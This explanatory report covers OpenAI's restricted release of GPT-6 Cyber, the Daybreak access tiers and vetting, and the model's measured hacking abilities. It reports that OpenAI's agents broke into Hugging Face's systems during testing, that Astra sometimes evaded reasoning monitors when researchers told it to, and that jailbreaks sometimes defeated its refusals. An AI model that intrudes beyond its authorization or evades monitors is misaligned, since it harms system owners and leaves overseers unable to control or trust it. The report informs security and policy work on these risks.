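# OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-6 Cyber to approved Daybreak Red customers

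## What OpenAI released in November 2026, and to whom

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, an AI model for security research, on November 5, 2026. Researchers use it to find exploitable flaws in software, build working attacks that show the flaws are real, and develop fixes. OpenAI initially limited access to a small group of customer organizations that it had vetted for offensive-style security work and then approved separately for this model.

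GPT-6 Cyber is a specially trained version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose flagship of September 2026. OpenAI rates both models as Critical, the top level for hacking ability in its risk policy, but it released Astra on much looser terms. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported that a limited set of organizations would get Astra first and that paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers would follow within days. OpenAI reserved only Astra's most powerful cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers, whereas it restricted all of GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers.

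### Testing a web server

Suppose an online shop runs its own web server, the computer that responds to customers' browsers. The page where customers upload photos does not check the type of file, so a stranger could upload a small program instead and get the server to run it. This missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the owner never meant to allow. An exploit is the code or sequence of actions that uses the flaw, which in this case is the disguised program and the request that makes the server run it. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if the people who could fix it do not know about it, because they have had zero days to repair it.

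The company hires penetration testers to attack the server and report how far they got, so that it learns about the flaw from them rather than from a real attacker. Red teaming is a broader exercise in which the hired attackers imitate a real adversary and the defending staff, the "blue team", try to catch them. Penetration testers write exploits because suspicious code may be harmless if another part of the system shields it, and a working exploit shows that the flaw is real. The company can also use the exploit to check the repair, since the same attack should fail once the patch is in place.

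In its setup guide for organizations, *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI suggests a task of this kind to customers who want to check that their access works. The sample request is for an exploit against a critical flaw disclosed in December 2025 in React Server Components, software for building websites. In the sample result, the attack leaves a marker on the vulnerable version, and the patched version rejects the same attack. The whole test runs on the tester's own machine.

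Hired security testers have permission to break into a system, but only within limits. Their contract sets an authorized scope, meaning the systems they may test and the actions they may take. A contract with an online shop might include its web server but exclude the payment processor's machines, which belong to another firm, and any action that would take the shop offline. If a tester finds a password on the web server that also opens the payment system, using it there requires no new skill, but it turns a commissioned test into a break-in. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, presents the model's ability to keep within such limits as one of its main attractions.

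### Why defenders run into refusals

A criminal could ask an AI model for the same things as the hired testers, in the same words. A request for an exploit against the upload page is dual-use, meaning it can serve both defenders and attackers, and nothing in its text shows whether a contract exists. Attackers can also falsely claim to have permission. AI companies therefore restrict hacking work in two places.

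System-level safeguards are filters outside the model that can block, slow or reroute a request. Model-level refusals come from the model itself, which its developers trained to decline certain tasks even when no filter intervenes. OpenAI's setup guide includes a sample refusal of a request to exploit a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on a machine without logging in. The model declines to build the exploit and instead offers a defensive checking tool, with notes on how to detect and repair the flaw.

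With that answer, the testers at the web server can describe the flaw, but they cannot show the company what an attacker would gain from it. Shao (2026), in *Fortune*'s *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, likewise explains that researchers break into servers to see what an attacker could gain from a flaw, and that restrictions on general-purpose models can stop both researchers and attackers because they use the same methods. The complaint was common by August, when Axios, in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

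OpenAI calls loosening these restrictions for approved users "reduced refusals", and each of the two layers has to be loosened in a different way. OpenAI can lift a filter for one customer and leave it in place for everyone else. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*, it let approved defenders use GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the system-level cyber screening of standard deployments. But lifting a filter does not change which requests the model itself has learned to refuse.

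OpenAI trains separate models for cyber work. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the predecessor of GPT-6 Cyber, started from GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI trained it to be better at specialized tasks such as finding zero-days and to refuse fewer of the riskier dual-use requests. One reason to train a separate model is that switching off a filter for trusted customers would leave the model's own refusals in place. Once a model will write exploits, much of the protection has to come from controlling who can log in, which is partly why the customer list matters so much.

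OpenAI warns approved customers that some safeguards and refusals remain, even at the highest level of access.

### The terms of November 5

Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity program, offers security tools and controlled access to models. The tools include a plugin that continuously scans a company's code and prepares patches for review. OpenAI controls access to the models through Trusted Access for Cyber, a vetting scheme older than Daybreak, and offers it in two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests, for work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red is for approved organizations that do penetration testing, exploit development and similar work, and it is the only tier with access to the specialized cyber models.

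Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, reported that OpenAI initially gave access only to a select group of approved Red customers, who reach the model through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding agent, Codex. Shao called this group a "small handful". OpenAI said that all Daybreak Red customers would get the model "over the coming weeks", but neither Riley nor Shao reported a firmer date.

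That day, OpenAI also began opening GPT-5.6-Cyber, until then its most capable cyber model, to every organization in the Red tier, including those not selected for GPT-6 Cyber. Riley also reported that defenders of critical infrastructure would have their own Red group, and that OpenAI was extending early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue to more organizations and to individual researchers.

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), which lists changes to its programming interface, has an entry for GPT-6 Cyber on the same date. The entry lists three uses for the model, which are investigating a vulnerability, reproducing it in a test environment where the user has permission to work, and verifying the fix. The web server example includes all three, and reproducing the vulnerability is the step that involves the exploit.

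TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), a software directory entry that draws on OpenAI's own model page, lists the model at $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens. A token is a word or part of one. These prices are ten times those of GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's cheaper general-purpose models. OpenAI tells applicants that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access.

### Codex, the Responses API and ChatGPT

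Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. To carry out a task, it can read a software project's files, run commands and edit the code, using a model the user has selected to work out the steps. It comes as an app and as a command-line tool, which programmers use by typing in a text window. The testers in the example would naturally use Codex to search the web server's source code.

The Responses API is a programming interface that lets a customer's own software send requests to an OpenAI model and get answers back, without anyone typing into a chat window. A security team might connect it to an internal system that collects suspected flaws overnight and sends each one to GPT-6 Cyber for testing.

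GPT-6 Cyber is not available in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's instructions for the model cover only Codex and the Responses API. An approved organization can sign in to Codex with its ChatGPT workspace, the shared account that a company's staff use, and run GPT-6 Cyber there. Some Daybreak functions also work in ChatGPT itself, under the same administrator controls, although OpenAI recommends Codex for them.

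There may be other technical routes to the model. According to TrustList, it also supports Chat Completions, another of OpenAI's programming interfaces. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies, also carries Daybreak, but OpenAI lists GPT-5.6-Cyber as the Red model there.

### The rollout since

On November 30, twenty-five days after the release, OpenAI still required separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, according to its Daybreak help page. Turning on Daybreak Red in a company's settings did not grant that approval. The version of the page online on November 21 had the same rule. OpenAI had promised on November 5 to open the model to all Red customers, but by the end of the month it had either not done so or not yet updated the page, and no news report of the change had appeared. It had kept the other half of that promise by then, and every Red organization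 was eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

The table gives the position on November 30. GPT-6.2 Astra is the newer general-purpose flagship, which OpenAI released after GPT-6 Cyber.

| Model | No Daybreak access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Reduced refusals |
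| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate model approval |

The exception for GPT-6 Astra lets people with Blue access get reduced refusals on it if their organization also holds Red approval. On November 21, OpenAI said it was still working on bringing reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers generally, and that work was also unfinished on November 30.

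The number of organizations with access to GPT-6 Cyber is unclear. Riley and Shao give no number beyond "select group" and "small handful", and they name no customers. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, posted on a personal blog the day after the release, O'Shei (2026) says security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks are using the model to sort and assess flaws. The post links only to an X post by OpenAI, and neither Riley's report nor Shao's confirms the three names. Riley does report that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the severity of flaws the model found in an early research campaign on Firefox and shipped fixes for many of them, but Mozilla could have done this without access to the model.

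## Why access is limited: hacking ability and the Critical rating

OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to a few customers to keep it from people who would use it for cyberattacks, Shao reported. The danger of such misuse depends on how well the model can hack and how readily it agrees to. OpenAI's risk ratings measure only ability, so the "Critical" rating only partly explains the restriction.

### What High and Critical mean

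The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous capabilities and setting the safeguards each rating requires. OpenAI first published it in December 2023, well before its models came near the levels it describes. The framework has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is rated High if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a larger scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real attacks. A hardened target has more than ordinary defenses, so an intruder can't take over the whole system through a single mistake.

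*Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before it released GPT-6 Astra, describes two ways a model can reach Critical. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them, all without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. A High model might do much of the hired testers' work on the online shop's server, while a Critical model could work unguided to find new ways into the well-defended software that the shop and millions of others rely on.

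Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development. The 2025 version committed OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate. By September 2026, OpenAI said the safeguards had to cover both malicious use and harmful actions the model takes without authorization. Such unauthorized actions are a risk inside the company even if no customer ever gets access.

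Neither rating determines who may use a model. OpenAI has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough, and limiting access to a short list of customers is only one of the safeguards it can choose.

OpenAI's models passed both the High and Critical thresholds within a year. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In July, it gave the same rating to all three GPT-5.6 models, according to its safety report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In September, Astra became the first model rated Critical.

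### What GPT-6 Cyber can do

ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a vulnerability specified by the testers into a working attack, not whether it can find vulnerabilities itself. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber succeeded on 48.5% of the test, GPT-6 Astra on 42.4% and GPT-5.6-Cyber on 32.1%.

GPT-6 Cyber scored about one and a half times as high as its predecessor, but only 14% higher than Astra, a general-purpose model. Astra beat the previous cyber model by 10.3 percentage points, nearly two-thirds of the 16.4-point gap between the two cyber models. Most of the improvement on this test therefore came with Astra, before OpenAI trained the cyber version. If Astra declined any of the tasks, the difference in skill between it and GPT-6 Cyber would be smaller than the difference in their scores.

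The results look more dramatic for the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, which controls each program's access to the machine's resources. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 kernel vulnerabilities, meaning it triggered the faulty behavior, and built working exploits for 948 of them (55%). Shao reported that 588 of the 948, about 62%, were previously unknown.

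To use any of these exploits, an attacker must already have ordinary access to a machine. The exploit then gives the attacker root privileges, the highest level of control. In the online shop, an intruder who got a program running through the photo upload page might at first be able to do only what the web server is allowed to do. A kernel flaw of this kind could then give the intruder control of the whole machine.

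GPT-6 Cyber exploited 5.7 times as many Linux vulnerabilities as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general-purpose flagship from July, which exploited 166. Both models ran in the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, so better tools are less likely to explain the difference. But Sol is a generation older and isn't a specialized cyber model, so the ratio combines the gains from Astra with the gains from cyber training. Testing Astra in the same harness would separate the two. Based on the ExploitGym scores, Astra would probably have come much closer to GPT-6 Cyber than Sol did.

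OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the automated pipeline the company used for the search. Groups of AI agents looked for flaws, and later stages checked which were real, assessed whether an attacker could exploit them and generated patches. One run cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's prices for outside developers. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) put this at roughly $1,280 per exploited vulnerability. A well-funded criminal group or a government could afford a run, so the model's high price would not keep such attackers out.

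The outside evidence is better for Firefox. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber produced evidence and repeatable tests for 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity. The model also showed that 30 known problems were more serious than earlier reports had indicated. Shao noted that developers and security researchers had inspected and hardened both Firefox and Linux for years, so neither was full of easily found vulnerabilities.

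Bot Mutiny points out that every figure in the announcement comes from OpenAI's own tests. Mozilla provided a partial check on the Firefox work, since it decided how severe the flaws were and had its own reasons not to exaggerate them. Bot Mutiny also cites a report by the news site Crypto Briefing that Mozilla credited OpenAI in the security advisory for Firefox 159.

### What outside testers found

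Irregular, a security lab that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI to evaluate Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the largest improvement on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges built on real software and hardware. Each challenge has a verifiable goal, but the testers don't plant a flaw or prepare a route to the goal. The model may have to discover a new vulnerability or exploit a known one in a realistic setup.

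Astra solved 86 of the challenges, about 2.5 times as many as Sol, which solved 34. Irregular had grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy ones to Sol's 14%, 30% of the medium ones to Sol's 15%, and 39% of the hard ones to Sol's 17%. Neither model solved any in the top group, Elite. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI model.

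During these tests, Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One, in a widely used database system, let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another, on an up-to-date phone, let an app alter or delete text messages it only had permission to read.

In a second suite of whole, multi-stage attacks, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for Sol, and it completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Astra barely improved on Sol in shorter tasks about evading detection, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%.

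Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The lab also found GPT-6 Cyber and Astra broadly comparable except on long multistep tasks.

Astra's failure against fully hardened targets seems inconsistent with the Critical definition, which requires success against hardened systems. OpenAI relied heavily on assessments led by its own experts, in which it reported that Astra completely took over a hardened browser. When the browser opened a prepared file, the attack escaped the sandbox, the barrier between web content and the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. Astra also gained root privileges on a hardened operating system. In Irregular's browser challenge, by contrast, the testers had switched the sandbox off, so the flaw Astra found would not have been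 enough for a complete takeover.

Both accounts can be true, because a model may defeat some hardened systems and fail against the best-defended ones, and the definition does not specify how strong the defenses must be. It does refer to "many" systems, while the expert assessments that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also cited two zero-days that Astra found and used during a test on recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. OpenAI had built that test because Astra scored 100% on the public benchmark ExploitBench, and some of the answers might have been in its training data. The evidence shows a large increase in ability, but OpenAI had to judge whether it amounted to "many" systems.

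A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later gave the rating independent support. On December 1, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practicing attacks). According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger security controls than an earlier range, and its designers planted no route in. Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs and Astra in 11, with Astra's twelfth run stopped by an unrelated technical fault.

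This bears on the second route to Critical, a complete attack on a hardened target. A simulated network that nobody is actively defending is easier to attack than a real one, but eleven successes in eleven completed runs are unlikely to be luck. AISI's headline result also shows that two general-purpose models OpenAI has released broadly can do this work when their cyber safeguards are disabled.

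### How OpenAI delayed and released Astra

OpenAI had not planned to release Astra this way. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it isolated its training systems better and expanded monitoring.

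In early August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Axios reported that OpenAI was delaying the model's release. OpenAI also held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra, and restarted the main one on August 28 under new security requirements. On September 1, it confirmed the Critical rating and said its safeguards were now sufficient for release. It released Astra on September 3.

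Some of the new safeguards protect against theft of the model or unauthorized actions by the model itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypts saved copies of Astra, has tightened control over who can open them, and monitors all internal work in which the model uses tools. The monitoring system alerts staff, who can stop the work. OpenAI built a similar system to monitor customers' use of Astra, and it automatically stops actions that look unauthorized.

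To limit misuse by customers, OpenAI concentrated on refusals and trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Such comparisons tend to favor newer models because attackers develop many of the test prompts against older ones, but system-level filters may catch a request that the model would have answered. OpenAI made Astra even more cautious with accounts it considers higher risk.

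OpenAI monitors the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, but this safeguard is weaker for Astra, which can control that text better than Sol can. In tests, Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers instructed it to. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) remarked on how odd it is that the model behaves better overall but is more capable of serious hacking and sometimes harder to monitor.

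According to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026), OpenAI also limited the public version of Astra at first, restricting its security work to tasks such as code review and patching. It blocked requests for a proof of concept, a small exploit that demonstrates a flaw. Only the trusted testers could use Astra for more advanced work, and OpenAI said access through Daybreak Blue would follow.

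OpenAI warned that the safeguards would cause ordinary users more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted and might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Ability and willingness

A Critical rating is neither sufficient nor necessary for OpenAI to keep a model from the public. OpenAI released Astra publicly despite its Critical rating, and it offered GPT-5.6-Cyber only to approved organizations even though it rated that model only High.

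| Model | Cyber rating | Trained to refuse fewer dual-use requests | Access at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | No | General |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | High | Yes | Approved organizations |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | No | General, in stages |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | Yes | A small group of approved organizations |

In both generations, OpenAI released the model that refuses more and restricted the one that refuses less. The ratings do not follow this pattern.

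Models can differ greatly in how often they refuse requests. Axios reported that in OpenAI's tests of the previous generation, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of requests, while Sol completed 1.5% on standard terms and 2% with Daybreak Blue access. Lack of skill cannot explain most of Sol's failures, since the same model built 166 Linux exploits for OpenAI's researchers. Blue access removed the filters outside the model but raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, so most of the refusals must have come from the model itself.

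OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, like its predecessor, to be more skilled at hacking and to refuse fewer requests. The published results suggest that it is only modestly more skilled than Astra. If so, a criminal with access to GPT-6 Cyber would mainly gain a model that agrees to help. A public release of GPT-6 Cyber would remove the protection that OpenAI's case for releasing Astra depends on.

Ability still matters, because a model that is willing to hack but cannot write a working exploit threatens nobody. It may also explain why OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to only a few Daybreak Red organizations on the same day that it opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to all of them. But GPT-5.6-Cyber had been available for almost three months by then, so OpenAI may simply start each cyber model with a small group and add customers as it gains experience.

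It is harder to explain why Daybreak Red organizations need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber but not for Astra with reduced refusals. Both models have the same rating, and OpenAI has loosened the safeguards on both in this tier. One plausible reason is that Astra keeps more of its trained refusals even after OpenAI lifts the filters, as Sol did. Another is that GPT-6 Cyber's advantage on the hardest tasks is larger than its ExploitGym score suggests. Irregular found a difference on long multistep tasks, which most closely resemble real attacks.

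Restricting GPT-6 Cyber protects the public only while Astra's safeguards work. An attacker who could reliably get past Astra's refusals and filters would have a model of similar ability without applying to Daybreak. Astra's own refusals sometimes failed in the jailbreak tests, but AISI's runs with the safeguards disabled do not measure how often an attacker could defeat the complete system.

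## Who qualifies and how OpenAI vets applicants

A company that wants to use GPT-6 Cyber needs OpenAI's approval twice, first for Daybreak Red and then for the model. OpenAI recommends that most security teams start with Daybreak Blue, and individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI can approve an organization for Blue, Red or both, but approval for Blue does not entitle an organization to Red.

### What each approval opens

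The table shows what each level of approval gave a customer on November 30, according to OpenAI's help page.

| Approval | General-purpose models with reduced refusals | General-purpose models with standard safeguards | Specialized cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | All | None |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | None |
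| Daybreak Red | All supported models | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Daybreak Red plus model approval | All supported models | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber, GPT-6 Cyber |

Some Red customers still have GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older specialized model. OpenAI no longer gives it to new customers and will remove it from its API on February 1, 2027.

Under an exception, Blue users in Red-approved organizations get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. The exception does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, which reduce refusals only if the organization has Red approval and turns Red on for the request.

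A researcher who has only Blue therefore gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on any of OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1 or GPT-6.2 models.

The tiers also differ in which requests a model will fulfill. OpenAI introduced them in August with *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which includes a sample request for a Mac program that bypasses Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies. Criminals use stolen cookies to enter accounts without a password, and red teams imitate these attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the request with and without Blue access, GPT-5.5-Cyber refused it even with Red access, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

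### Who can apply

Only business and enterprise organizations can apply for Red. OpenAI says some individuals may have access as an exception, but it offers other individuals no way to request one.

Any employee can start an organization's application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. One application covers access through the API, ChatGPT and Codex.

OpenAI has a separate form for governments. It links to the form under a heading about both tiers but says further down the page that Red is only for business and enterprise organizations, so it is unclear whether a government agency can get Red.

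Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, which OpenAI's help pages do not list. OpenAI tells people there that it cannot approve their accounts under its current identity checks and eligibility rules, but may add regions later. Buying more from OpenAI does not exempt an applicant from any of these rules.

OpenAI restricts Daybreak to a customer's internal security work and excludes "externally offered security services". The online shop's own security staff could apply for Red to test the server, but OpenAI directs companies that serve outside customers, such as penetration testing firms, to its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. The distinction between internal and external work is not always clear, because OpenAI also lets ordinary Daybreak customers test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorization.

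The partner program gives some companies indirect access to the restricted models. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists among the members the consultancies Accenture and PwC, the security firm SpecterOps, and technology companies such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Partners can hold Blue or Red access and use it in penetration tests, incident response and repairs for their customers. The access stays with the partner, so customers would receive findings and fixes but could not send requests to the model.

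Hiring a partner may be the only realistic way for a small company without a security team to benefit from a Red model. OpenAI expanded the program three months before releasing GPT-6 Cyber, and partners presumably need separate approval for that model, like everyone else in Red.

### How OpenAI reviews an organization

An organization starts its application with an intake form. It then goes through a Know Your Business check, which banks also use to confirm that a company exists and who is behind it. Persona, an identity-verification company, emails the contact named on the form to complete the check. OpenAI then does its own eligibility and suitability checks and tells the applicant which tiers, models and products it may use. OpenAI's setup guide gives no timetable for the review.

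OpenAI may ask applicants about their organization and its cybersecurity capabilities, the defensive work they want to do, and the OpenAI account they expect to use. It may also ask for information to help verify them. OpenAI says its decision depends on factors such as identity and trust verification, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem.

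An honest, competent applicant could still do badly on the last of these factors. The online shop protects itself and its customers, while a browser maker protects everyone who uses its browser. If OpenAI gives this factor much weight, a clean record won't be enough for a small business to overcome the advantage of large software and security companies. Favoring those companies would fit OpenAI's stated aim of equipping defenders before attackers use AI at scale, since a fix in widely used software protects many organizations at once.

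OpenAI also requires legal attestations, which are formal statements that a customer can be held to. A false attestation would give OpenAI grounds to cut the customer off, but a determined liar could easily make one. Customers must also agree to OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy.

The questions OpenAI lists do not require applicants to prove that a system's owner has authorized a particular test. The review can establish who an applicant is and what it says it will do, but it happens before the customer sends any requests. If the shop's testers later find a password for the payment processor's system, the vetting would not stop them from using it.

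An organization approved for Red must also enforce single sign-on wherever it uses that tier. Employees then log in through the company's own system, so the company can more easily shut out someone who leaves. To use GPT-6 Cyber, the organization needs OpenAI to approve it for the model and verify its security setup, which by default includes a list of network addresses from which it may send requests. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that, the day before the release, OpenAI officials told journalists about additional identity and account-security requirements.

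### The individual route to Blue

When an organization applies, OpenAI reviews its business and plans. Most of OpenAI's published requirements for individuals concern account security. An individual applicant must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that replaces passwords with stronger sign-in methods.

Applicants first set up two or more secure ways to sign in, and one of these has to work on more than one device. At least one must be a physical security key, a small device that the person connects to a computer or phone to sign in. The applicant then saves a set of recovery keys, signs in again, verifies their identity and chooses which physical key to use for Daybreak. Completing every step does not guarantee approval.

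The physical key must meet FIDO2, an industry standard for signing in without a password, and must store its secret in a form nobody can copy to another device. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. OpenAI also rejects the TrustKey T110 and T120 and gives no reason.

These rules guard against stolen accounts. A criminal who took over a vetted researcher's account would get the same reduced refusals without being vetted. Advanced Account Security turns off password sign-in, along with codes sent by email or text message, so a criminal cannot sign in with a password the researcher was tricked into revealing. However, a researcher who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently, and OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass the setting.

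In August, OpenAI announced that all individual Daybreak accounts would need a physical key from September 1, 2026. Its later help pages list an October 1 deadline for existing users to meet the account-security requirements and give no reason for the change.

A user who turns off Advanced Account Security or no longer has a qualifying key can lose Daybreak access. To regain it, the user has to fix the problem, verify their identity again and go through another review. Individual Blue users have to meet the requirements even if they belong to a company's ChatGPT Business workspace. Enterprise-managed accounts cannot use Advanced Account Security, so their holders have to get access through their employer.

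OpenAI corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed Blue from the affected individual accounts. It apologized and invited the account owners to reapply under the current requirements, but did not promise to restore their access. In its notice, OpenAI did not say how many accounts were affected or whether the error had let in people who should have failed the check.

### Critical infrastructure and access credits

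OpenAI may have created the new Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure so that it can loosen safeguards for them while keeping those safeguards in place for other Red customers. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI lists assistance with attacks on industrial systems among the risks of GPT-6 Cyber, but a water company might need that kind of help to test the controllers that run its own pumps.

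Neither Bot Mutiny nor Riley explains which organizations qualify for the group or whether its members automatically get GPT-6 Cyber. Johnson reports that OpenAI has also announced a partnership with Dragos, which specializes in protecting industrial equipment from cyberattacks.

Cost can keep defenders out even if OpenAI approves them. Most volunteer projects could not pay for anything like OpenAI's $1.2 million search for Linux flaws. On September 3, the day it released Astra, OpenAI announced in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* a $1 billion program for organizations that protect essential services in the United States and abroad. The program pays for training, technical support and partnerships as well as subsidized access, so only part of the money will go toward using the models.

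Critical infrastructure organizations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can request subsidized access through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. Applicants describe what their organization protects and how the credits would help it find, prioritize and fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI warns that applying does not guarantee funding or access to any model. Credits reduce the price, but applicants still need approval. A volunteer maintainer without a business or enterprise organization might receive credits and still be unable to apply for Red.

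### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI names the factors it considers but has not published how it weighs them or what score, if any, an applicant must reach. It also has not published the number of applications, approvals or rejections, so outsiders cannot tell whether Red is hard to get or whether most serious applicants eventually receive it.

OpenAI has not explained how it chose the first GPT-6 Cyber customers. Before releasing its previous cyber model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, in August, it gave early access to what it called "trusted customer partners". The launch announcement quotes Jared Atkinson, SpecterOps' chief technology officer, who said the model had needed less than a day for problems that earlier models had failed to solve in weeks. If OpenAI chose the first GPT-6 Cyber customers in the same way, companies it already worked with had an advantage.

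Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, two of the three companies that O'Shei named as GPT-6 Cyber users, belong to the partner program. Their membership makes the claim more plausible but does not confirm it.

Individuals who fail verification learn little about why. They can try again if the process offers another attempt, but OpenAI's support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks. Some secrecy makes sense, because criminals could use a published scoring system to write convincing applications. Rejection rates would help them much less, so OpenAI could publish those at little risk.

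### Complaints about access

Independent researchers, small security firms and volunteer maintainers have the most reason to object to these rules. The launch reports by Riley, Shao, Johnson and Bot Mutiny do not quote anyone OpenAI had excluded from GPT-6 Cyber, or any OpenAI response to complaints about exclusion. All four reports appeared within about a week of the release, so the lack of complaints in them is weak evidence that nobody objects.

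Earlier complaints were mainly about the refusals that Axios reported in August. Some researchers already approved for GPT-5.5-Cyber also had requests refused. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed nearly all the requests in a test where GPT-5.5-Cyber had completed only 57.3%. This helped organizations with Red access but not researchers limited to Blue, because the model available to them, GPT-5.6 Sol, still completed almost none of the test requests.

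Independent researchers who develop exploits have a strong case for access to the models built for that work. Blue does not provide them, and individuals cannot apply for Red. OpenAI can check a registered company more easily than an individual, and a company probably has more to lose if it breaks the rules. But registration does not show that every employee is honest, and an established independent researcher may have a long public record of reporting flaws responsibly. OpenAI could accept that record as evidence, perhaps with a sponsor or tighter limits on use.

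Volunteer maintainers lose less because Blue supports code review, assessment of reported flaws and patch testing, which make up much of their security work. They may still need a working exploit to determine whether a reported flaw is dangerous, and Blue is much less likely to provide one. Some projects benefit without any access, as when OpenAI reported the flaws it found in Firefox and Linux to their developers, but OpenAI chooses which projects to examine.

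People already approved for Blue had a different complaint, and OpenAI did reply to it. According to Johnson, the company told members the week before the launch that it would start using data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, including its safeguards against misuse. This would apply even to users who had opted out of data sharing. Some users were angry because they feared OpenAI would use their work to train models that competed with their businesses.

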